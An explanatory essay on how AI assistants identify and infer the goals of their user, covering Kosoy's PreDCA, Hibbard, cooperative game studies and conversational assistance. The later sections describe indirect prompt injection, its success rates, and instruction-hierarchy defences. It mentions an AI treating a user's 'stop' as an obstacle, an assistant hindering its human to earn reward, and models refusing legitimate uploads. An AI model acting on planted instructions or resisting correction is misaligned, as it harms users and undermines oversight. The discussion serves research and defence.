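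Nearness here is causal. The AI's *future cone* contains everything it can affect once it has started. The *past cone* of a later time t contains everything that can affect the AI by then. An agent in both cones can be influenced by the AI and influence it back before t. The nearest agent is the one for which this can happen soonest.

If the civilisation is a thousand light years away, its t is at least 2,000 years. Ana can read a line on the screen and nod at the camera within two seconds. But the cat might prick up its ears at a beep within one second, so selecting by speed alone could identify the cat as the user.

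Kosoy therefore also uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the AI prints one of eight symbols at random, and one of them makes the computer beep. Ana sees the symbol, so she gets 3 bits of information, while the cat notices only whether the computer beeped and gets 0.54 bits on average.

| Precursor | How it could have prevented the AI | Class | Soonest influence back on the AI | Information about the symbol by then |
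|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not switching it on | Benign | 2 seconds | 3 bits |
| Her brother | Talking her out of it | Benign | Hours, by phone | Whatever Ana tells him |
| The cat | Gnawing the cable | Irrelevant | 1 second | 0.54 bits |
| Distant civilisation | Invading long ago | Irrelevant | 2,000 years | Almost none |

The AI gets less information about Ana than she gets about it, because a camera can't record every nerve signal. Kosoy suggests choosing a t short enough that only the user should qualify, then taking the agent in both cones at the highest level of mutual information.

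The precursor test is still necessary because without it, the AI could build a new agent that reads every symbol instantly, and this puppet would become the AI's user.

This method can tell Ana from her brother, which none of the tests for agency could do. It works because Ana is the one sitting at the desk. The designers no longer have to label her or her keystrokes, but they still have to control who is in front of the AI when it starts. If a burglar switched it on, it would presumably serve the burglar.

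### Helping the Ana of noon

In the last stage, assistance, the AI infers the user's utility function only from what the user did before the AI existed, then acts on it. Many programs would have produced the same past behaviour, so the AI assumes the one with the highest agency score. Different hypotheses may contain different users. Kosoy suggests putting their utility functions on a common scale and adding them up, or letting each hypothesis vote on what to do, weighted by its probability.

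Identifying the user by the past removes any reason for the AI to change the user. Suppose that at three o'clock the AI drugs or persuades Ana so that she wants only paperclips. This altered Ana couldn't have prevented the AI from starting at noon, because it was already running when she came into existence. She also exists only because of what the AI did, and the test for precursors excludes every agent whose existence depends on the AI's behaviour. The precursor is Ana as she was before noon, and nothing that happens later can change what she wanted then. Kosoy notes that this would hold even if the AI took people apart.

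So John Wentworth's worry about an AI that drugs or replaces the person it serves doesn't apply. Soto adds that the human has no channel for stating preferences, so the AI can't tamper with one. The AI could still tamper with its own camera, but it would know that the resulting images weren't evidence about Ana as she was before noon.

The drawback is that Ana can't simply change her mind. If she comes to prefer tea next year for reasons of her own, the AI will respect that only as far as she would have wanted it to at noon. She probably would have, since most people want room to change. But in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), Soto worries that the AI would also preserve the quirks of one person or one civilisation, because even a very good theory may not be able to separate them from what people really value. Kosoy replied that she didn't consider this kind of lock-in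 a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she cares about fulfilling people's current preferences, which can include the long-term flourishing of humanity.

### The simulation worry

The "malign" class exists because of a problem that Kosoy and Appel illustrate with two imaginary superintelligences, Kappa and Mu. Kappa is an AI in our world. Mu lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours, so it runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't tell from its observations whether it is in the real world or in one of Mu's simulations.

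Kappa will probably prefer the simpler explanation. If Kappa describes the world from its own viewpoint, each explanation must include rules for locating its camera and motors in the universe, and Mu can design the simulation so that these rules are short. If that makes the simulation hypothesis 20 bits shorter overall, and Kappa halves the probability for each extra bit, the simulation starts out about a million times more likely than the real world. More observations don't help, because Mu keeps the simulation accurate until Kappa can take an irreversible step in Mu's favour. The hypothesis can mislead Kappa even if Mu doesn't exist.

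In PreDCA, the AI could mistake Mu for its user. Mu is a precursor in this hypothesis because it could have decided not to run the simulation. Physicalist hypotheses don't need the extra rules about cameras and motors, so Mu loses that advantage. However, Soto notes that some simulated worlds might still be much simpler to describe than ours.

Soto doubted that classification could solve this. An AI that considers enough hypotheses will find some with simulators that closely resemble humans, so a rough model of the brain wouldn't exclude them. Soto's main concern was that PreDCA still depends on searching an enormous space and filtering out the dangerous parts, which also makes other approaches to AI safety risky.

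Kosoy answered that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. She compared the situation to cryptography, where the variety of possible attacks is also enormous, but some protocols resist all of them as long as their assumptions hold. Her 2023 successor to PreDCA, *Physicalist Superimitation*, has no classifier. For each hypothesis, the AI goes through these steps:

1. Find all the agents.
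2. Find the user, meaning any agent whose causal loop with the AI is tight enough to pass a threshold.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user.

In the new version, the AI is switched on in a room with its user. The user sees everything that the AI outputs, and a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. Kosoy warns that the room mustn't contain any other agents, so Ana's cat would have to be kept out. She compares what could happen otherwise to *The Fly*, the horror film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

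Soto suggested that a simulator could still cheat by reading the AI's outputs faster than the simulated user does. Kosoy replied that the AI would then find two users and discard the hypothesis. Soto asked whether the simulator could also slow the user down enough to cross the threshold. Kosoy thought not, because a simulation that fools the AI has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including how quickly the user responds to it. Small delays in parts the AI can't see wouldn't be enough. She was more concerned about a simulation so coarse that the user in it no longer counts as an agent, and suggested widening the definition of an agent to cover such cases.

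Kosoy also hopes to show that the AI and its user would reach the same conclusions about simulations. According to her *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, two physicalist agents in the same universe will end up with similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Suppose someone simulates Alice, who spends her days with Bob. The simulation has to include Bob, so Bob has as much reason as Alice to think he is in it. If the conjecture holds, an AI that shares a room with Ana would never accept a simulation hypothesis that Ana, reasoning well, would reject.

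The argument is a plausible conjecture, but it applies only if Ana reasons as a physicalist agent. Kosoy says it is unclear whether people do. If Ana instead reasons from her own viewpoint, she and the AI could disagree about simulations even with the same evidence.

Kosoy calls the new protocol superimitation because the AI pursues the same goals as another agent but much more effectively, for example by computing faster. She compares one possible version to CIRL because the human and the AI act side by side. Unlike in CIRL, the AI knows the human's whole policy in advance and infers the goal from that, so it learns nothing more from the human's actions.

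### Weak points in the theory

Kosoy's first concern about PreDCA was that the definition of a precursor might have serious holes, and she described one. Suppose the AI is certain that Ana switched it on. The definition requires it to consider what would have happened if she hadn't, but in this framework, assuming something that a hypothesis rules out produces a contradiction rather than an alternative history. The AI would then fail to recognise Ana as a precursor because it was certain that she had created it. Kosoy proposes also using vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which describe the world in the same way but leave open whether Ana pressed the switch.

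Her second concern was the classifier. She had no concrete plan for building one and thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science. The successor avoids this problem but needs well-chosen thresholds for agency and closeness.

The third was that the AI wouldn't defer to people for long. Once it is confident that it has found its user and understood what they want, it follows their instructions only as far as the inferred utility function favours doing so. A confident robot in the off-switch game also gains little from waiting, but there the human's next action is still evidence. If Ana shouts "stop" at five past twelve, an AI that has settled on the wrong goal may treat this as an obstacle. Kosoy thinks that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could help, and suggests adding a principle to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. She also doubts that deference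 is a clear enough concept to build on. This is still a serious weakness in practice, since the coffee example shows how the AI could confidently infer the wrong goal.

Soto raised another problem with the bridge transform. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, and another searches for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other can't, so a computer that runs only the first still carries information about the output of the second. The bridge transform counts both as running because it detects which outputs the world has information about, which isn't quite the same as detecting which programs the world runs.

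This would be alarming if it made the AI infer people who aren't there. Soto imagined a program that simulates a person in a room, gives them an electric shock if a contradiction turns up, and reports whether they screamed. An ordinary search for contradictions has the same output, so it might seem to imply a person in pain. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person produces many outputs besides the one bit about the scream. The ordinary search carries no information about those, so the AI wouldn't conclude that there was a person. Soto accepted this.

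The most serious objection was to the *monotonicity principle*, which the original theory imposes on a physicalist agent's values. Under this principle, running an additional program can never make things worse. The agent can value a happy life, but it can't object to a program that consists only of suffering. If Ana objects to such a program, the AI can't represent her wishes correctly. Kosoy thought the damage might be limited, since the AI would have no strong reason to run such programs either. But in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

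Soto expected that only a theoretical breakthrough would fix this. Kosoy has since reported a proposed solution, which she considers potentially very important because monotonicity was by far the biggest issue with both the theory and the protocol. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. If this version holds up, it removes the most obvious mismatch between what people want and the goals the AI can pursue for them. The problem of inferring what people want from their behaviour would remain.

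### Testing the definition of an agent

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* came from a team in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team had a month, and planned to construct model agents on paper, check whether Kosoy's definition classified them sensibly, and fix the definition where it didn't. They hoped to eventually use it in a working IRL system.

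Kosoy welcomed the project but called its scope extremely ambitious. She thought real-world demonstrations would take many people many years, and the team clarified that they meant only artificial toy settings. She was fairly optimistic about the definition of g, but described the formula for inferring an agent's goal as her best guess after brief thought and said she was far from confident that it was correct.

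She recommended proving theorems first. One would show that the long-run goals of a sufficiently intelligent agent follow almost unambiguously from its behaviour. Another would show that an AI with better information can infer an agent's goal and then achieve more for that agent than the agent could alone.

The first is harder than it looked. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, given the same prior beliefs, then the two functions are equivalent in every respect that matters in the long run. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. The conjecture covered only the easiest case, a perfectly rational agent whose beliefs the observer already knows. Ana is not perfectly rational, and the observer does not already know her beliefs.

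Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the protocol was still an informal model and that most of the work remained to be done. She wanted to develop the general theory of agents before working out the protocol in detail, so her recent posts are about statistical learning theory, including how quickly a learner can make good decisions when its hypotheses are sets of probabilities.

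## Labelled inputs and learned models of people

Kosoy's protocol would let an AI find its user without labels, but it has not been implemented. People who build working assistants usually label the human's input for the program and train a model of how people act so that the program can interpret that input.

### Describing a person to a machine

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, suggested a middle course in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in which the designers describe the human and the system looks for whatever fits the description. Hibbard wanted to prevent self-delusion, in which a system gets a high score by altering its own observations. His system therefore learns a model of the world from its observations and calculates its score from the state of that model.

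Designers have to write the goal before the system has learned the model, so they don't know what the model will contain. For chess, they could program the whole model themselves. For the physical world, Hibbard proposed putting *specifications* into the goal, which an algorithm later matches to parts of the learned model. A specification of Ana might include her name and address, a description of her appearance, and some photographs and recordings. If nothing in the model matches, the system may fail, or it may keep learning in case something matches later. Hibbard thought people do much the same when they learn about the world and then attach their motivations to parts of it, such as their mothers.

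In his worked example, the world consists of three on/off variables, s, r and v. The system observes s and v, and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses r, the variable it doesn't observe. The system could fake its observations but has no reason to, because r always equals the previous value of s, so only a true observation of s tells it what to guess next. The specification "the variable that is not observed" works because exactly one variable in the learned model fits it.

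Finding Ana is much harder than finding r. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm exists for matching specifications to a learned model, but doesn't discuss how it would work. A reader in an online discussion asked whether this ignores the main problem, which seems fair. Photographs of Ana also match her twin, a video call with her, and a poster of her on the wall. Software for recognising people has improved greatly since 2011, and the matching will be easier still if "human" is a natural category, as Rohin Shah argued.

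In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) kept the two-step design and added a way to learn what people want. He argued that people can't describe their values adequately with rules, so a system should learn those values statistically. To remove the system's incentive to change people's values, he proposed judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. Kosoy's protocol similarly serves Ana as she was before the AI started.

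### Cooking with a partner

Most researchers avoid the matching problem by giving the human a fixed place in the program. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied what a program still needs to learn about people once that place is fixed, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both know the goal, so there is no θ to infer and the only difficulty is coordination.

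By 2019, programs had beaten experts at several competitive games after practising against copies of themselves. When a program expects perfect play in a strictly competitive game, a human opponent's mistakes can only help it, but in a cooperative game the same expectation can hurt both players. In an example from the paper, a program chooses a route worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner plays imperfectly and they get 1 point.

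Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each of five kitchens. They trained a model on half of the data to imitate human play, then used it as the program's partner in the game. They treated the model's choices as part of the environment's dynamics, as in an assistance POMDP but without a hidden goal. They trained a second imitation model on the other half of the data to stand in for a real person in tests.

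Programs that had practised only with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with the stand-in, with which the program that had practised with the human model did far better. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one of three programs. The program trained with human data scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some cases it did better with a person than two people did together.

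The benefit came mainly from flexibility. In a kitchen with two pots, the program trained with human data used both, while the program that had practised with itself used only the top one and would wait for soup from it while the person filled the other. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that an erratic practice partner would make a program more robust regardless of whether the partner resembled a person, because practising with a varied population of programs hadn't helped much.

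The advantage was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because real people adapt. In the narrowest kitchen, the self-taught programs kept trying to deliver soup the same way even when someone blocked them, and people learned to move. A fixed imitation model never learns this, so a program trained with it can't learn to take advantage of human adaptability. Relying on the model can also cause failures. One program planned its moves assuming its partner would behave exactly like the model, and it got stuck in loops when the stand-in behaved differently.

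The software specifies which cook each of these programs controls, and the only other cook is the human, so no program had to identify its partner.

### Building with a partner

Laidlaw and colleagues also hid the goal from the assistant. In their version of Minecraft, the world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The goal, θ, is the blueprint of a house, which only the human sees, as a transparent overlay. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

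To train the assistant, they first needed a simulated human who builds the way people do. They compared eight candidates with recordings of real builders. Four of them show the pattern:

| Simulated human | Error in predicting people who build alone | Share of house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to maximise reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by searching ahead (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
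| Imitates recorded builders | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates builders and searches ahead (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the researchers set it up to approximate the noisily rational human that most IRL methods assume. The resulting model builds much faster than people and predicts them worst. Pure imitation predicts them best, but its small mistakes add up, so it builds more slowly than they do. The last model uses imitation to suggest plausible moves and favours those that bring the house closer to the blueprint. It predicts people almost as well as pure imitation and builds at nearly their speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose it for their final assistant. Assistants that had trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when paired with other simulated humans.

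The assistant can't keep a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Instead, a neural network takes everything that has happened so far as input and outputs a probability for each type of block at every position in the grid, which is 1,100 positions × 10 block types = 11,000 numbers. Suppose a position is empty and the network gives stone a probability of 70%, wood 20% and air 10%. Placing stone there earns 1 point with probability 0.7 and loses 1 point with probability 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.4. If stone had a probability below 50%, placing it would lose points on average, and the assistant should wait for more evidence.

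The network learns these probabilities from simulated games in which the training program has access to the blueprint. It also learns to predict the human's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the go and chess program, then uses both predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. The assistant's inferences from human actions therefore depend on how the simulated human behaved in training, just as the robot's belief in CIRL depends on the assumed human policy.

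Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training an assistant directly with PPO. The assistant contributed nothing to the house, and several modifications raised its share only to about 7%. They think an untrained assistant mostly makes mistakes with blocks, so it learns to leave them alone before it learns to infer what the human wants. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant might keep the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

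With the new method, AssistanceZero, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. In a smaller test, a version without memory contributed almost nothing, which suggests that the assistant with memory inferred the goal from the human's earlier actions. The researchers also trained two assistants in ways similar to how language models are trained, one to predict builders' actions and one to imitate an expert helper. With the final simulated human, these assistants built 2% to 3% of the house.

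Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they had. Participants needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if AssistanceZero had built the walls a block too tall, the participant could remove one of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

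That correction makes sense only if the assistant knows who removed the block. For every position in the grid, its input records which player is standing there and which player last placed or broke a block there. In the study, software detected the participant's actions in Minecraft and passed them on as the human's. If a friend had taken over the mouse halfway through, the friend's actions would have been labelled as the same player's, and the assistant would have started to infer the friend's house from them while still counting the participant's earlier actions as evidence for it.

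### Assistance by conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating chat messages as actions, so that the same approach could train language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have since defined a *conversational assistance game*, in which θ is a description in ordinary language of what the user wants. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. It fixes a user policy by using a language model to simulate the user, proposes several possible intents, and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then estimates whether a question is worth asking.

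Suppose Ana's request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each message she has to write to clarify subtracts 0.1. If she can't correct a wrong response, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking which meaning she intended is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct it and the mistake does no other harm, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95, which makes it better than asking.

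REVOIR behaved this way in tests on ambiguous questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, it was the only method that needed fewer clarifications overall. In a simulated household, it had to cook for people with preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. All the users were simulated, though those in the question-answering test agreed with human judges about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

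Other recent work makes the human in the model more realistic. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people can't read a robot's beliefs, although many CIRL methods assume they can. In their version, the human infers the robot's beliefs from its actions and teaches accordingly. The robot still observes the human's actions and knows they are the human's. In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant doesn't see the state the human sees and has to rely on the human's actions, so a forged action would be especially damaging.

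Nguyen-Hien and colleagues divide messages into requests, questions, answers and corrections, and define the set of user messages separately from the assistant's. The speaker of a message is therefore never ambiguous in the mathematics. In the working system, though, a language model takes the conversation as input and estimates which intents fit it. If the conversation also contained a web page, that model would have to distinguish the page's sentences from the user's.

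### When a web page sounds like the user

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning. Software inserts markers that assign each stretch of text a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The user role thus serves as the action channel. The roles form an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and material that arrives through a tool counts as information, not instructions. The hierarchy also determines whom the model should obey when people disagree, which the model could not work out from any amount of observation.

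The marker matters because the same words mean different things from different sources. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Ana wants to send her tax folder to a certain address. The chance that she would ask her assistant to send it is 50% if she wants this, and one in 10,000, by mistake, if she doesn't. A request in her own message therefore multiplies the odds that she wants this by 5,000 and raises the probability to about 83%. If the request instead appears on a web page that she asked the assistant to summarise, the probability should stay at 0.1%, because whoever wrote the page would have written it whatever Ana wanted.

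If an assistant treats the sentence on the page as if it came from Ana, it sends the folder. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. It is misattribution in a deployed system. Unlike in the cellar example, where the sensors gave the robot a false record of the supervisor's action, the software here marks the source correctly, but the model fails to use the marker.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether language models rely on role markers to identify the source of a text. They put identical copies of ordinary web text inside the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the copies were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside the tool marker.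 If the models relied on the marker, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool text. Instead, it gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% in four models, and the tool role never more than 20%. The messages' resemblance to user text had more effect than the marker.

This confusion also predicts behaviour. In 1,000 trials, the researchers hid the same harmful command in web pages and varied the words around it. The model obeyed 2% of the time when its internal activity represented the command as least like a user's, and 70% of the time when it represented the command as most like a user's. All four models are fairly small by current standards, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models.

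Hadfield-Menell was also the first author of the CIRL paper, but the 2026 paper treats the problem as one of computer security and doesn't discuss assistance games. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues model conversation as an assistance game but don't discuss planted instructions. Both lines of work depend on whether a message really comes from the user.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and attacks through outside material succeeded more often than direct ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a second competition, which concentrated on planted instructions. In that one, 464 people made 272,000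 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions had similar overall success rates, but their tasks and models differed, so the results don't show whether defences improved.

Even if a single attack is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who can keep trying may get through. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of success rose to 78.6%, and extra safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the total would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. In a restricted coding environment, the same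 model withstood all 200 attempts even without extra safeguards. Limiting what an assistant can read and do seems to help more than adding filters.

Training can strengthen the hierarchy itself. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions while another program searched for new attacks. The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, eliminating almost two thirds of its failures. OpenAI reports that the score rose from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developer and user but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer. Conversation quality declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older model falling from 71% to 66%.

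Larger models have improved too, though unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when an automated attacker posing as a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. The rate was 3.77% when the attack instructions were hidden in emails, web pages and other content. Both rates come from OpenAI's own tests and don't measure the chance of a breach in normal use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

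Ye and colleagues doubt that better scores mean models have learned to tell who is speaking. They think models mostly memorise what known attacks look like, which would explain why skilled human attackers can still break models with near-perfect scores. A model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will also sometimes refuse Ana when she wants to upload one, even though the decision should be hers. Ye and colleagues mention other defences, such as marking the source of text continuously or building the role into the model's internal representation of every word. Their classifier could show whether these defences make the model identify roles correctly or only add to the patterns it has memorised.

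### The person behind the marker

Even if these defences worked perfectly, so that a model could always identify which words had arrived through the user's channel, it could still not identify who had sent them. Suppose intruders send one in 10,000 of the messages from Ana's account. Ana asks her assistant to empty her savings in one of every 100,000 messages she sends, while intruders ask for this in one of every five. Intruders' requests to empty her savings then make up one in 50,000 of all messages from the account, and Ana's make up about one in 100,000, so about two in three such requests come from an intruder.

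The marker is enough for ordinary requests, because intruders are rare and most of what they ask for does little harm. For requests involving the savings account, the assistant needs evidence from outside the channel. It could call Ana's phone, which would help unless the intruder has that too. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't help, because the intruder would answer.

A phone call can establish that Ana sent the message, but not that she was free to refuse. Someone standing next to her may be threatening her. Or she may have copied a paragraph from a web page into her message without noticing that it contained an instruction. The user marker is then correct, but the instruction is no better evidence of what she wants than it was on the page. The assistant's model of Ana therefore has to include the possibility that she is under pressure or passing on someone else's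 words. The simulated builders and users in these experiments always act on their own goals, so the assistants that worked with them never had to account for this.
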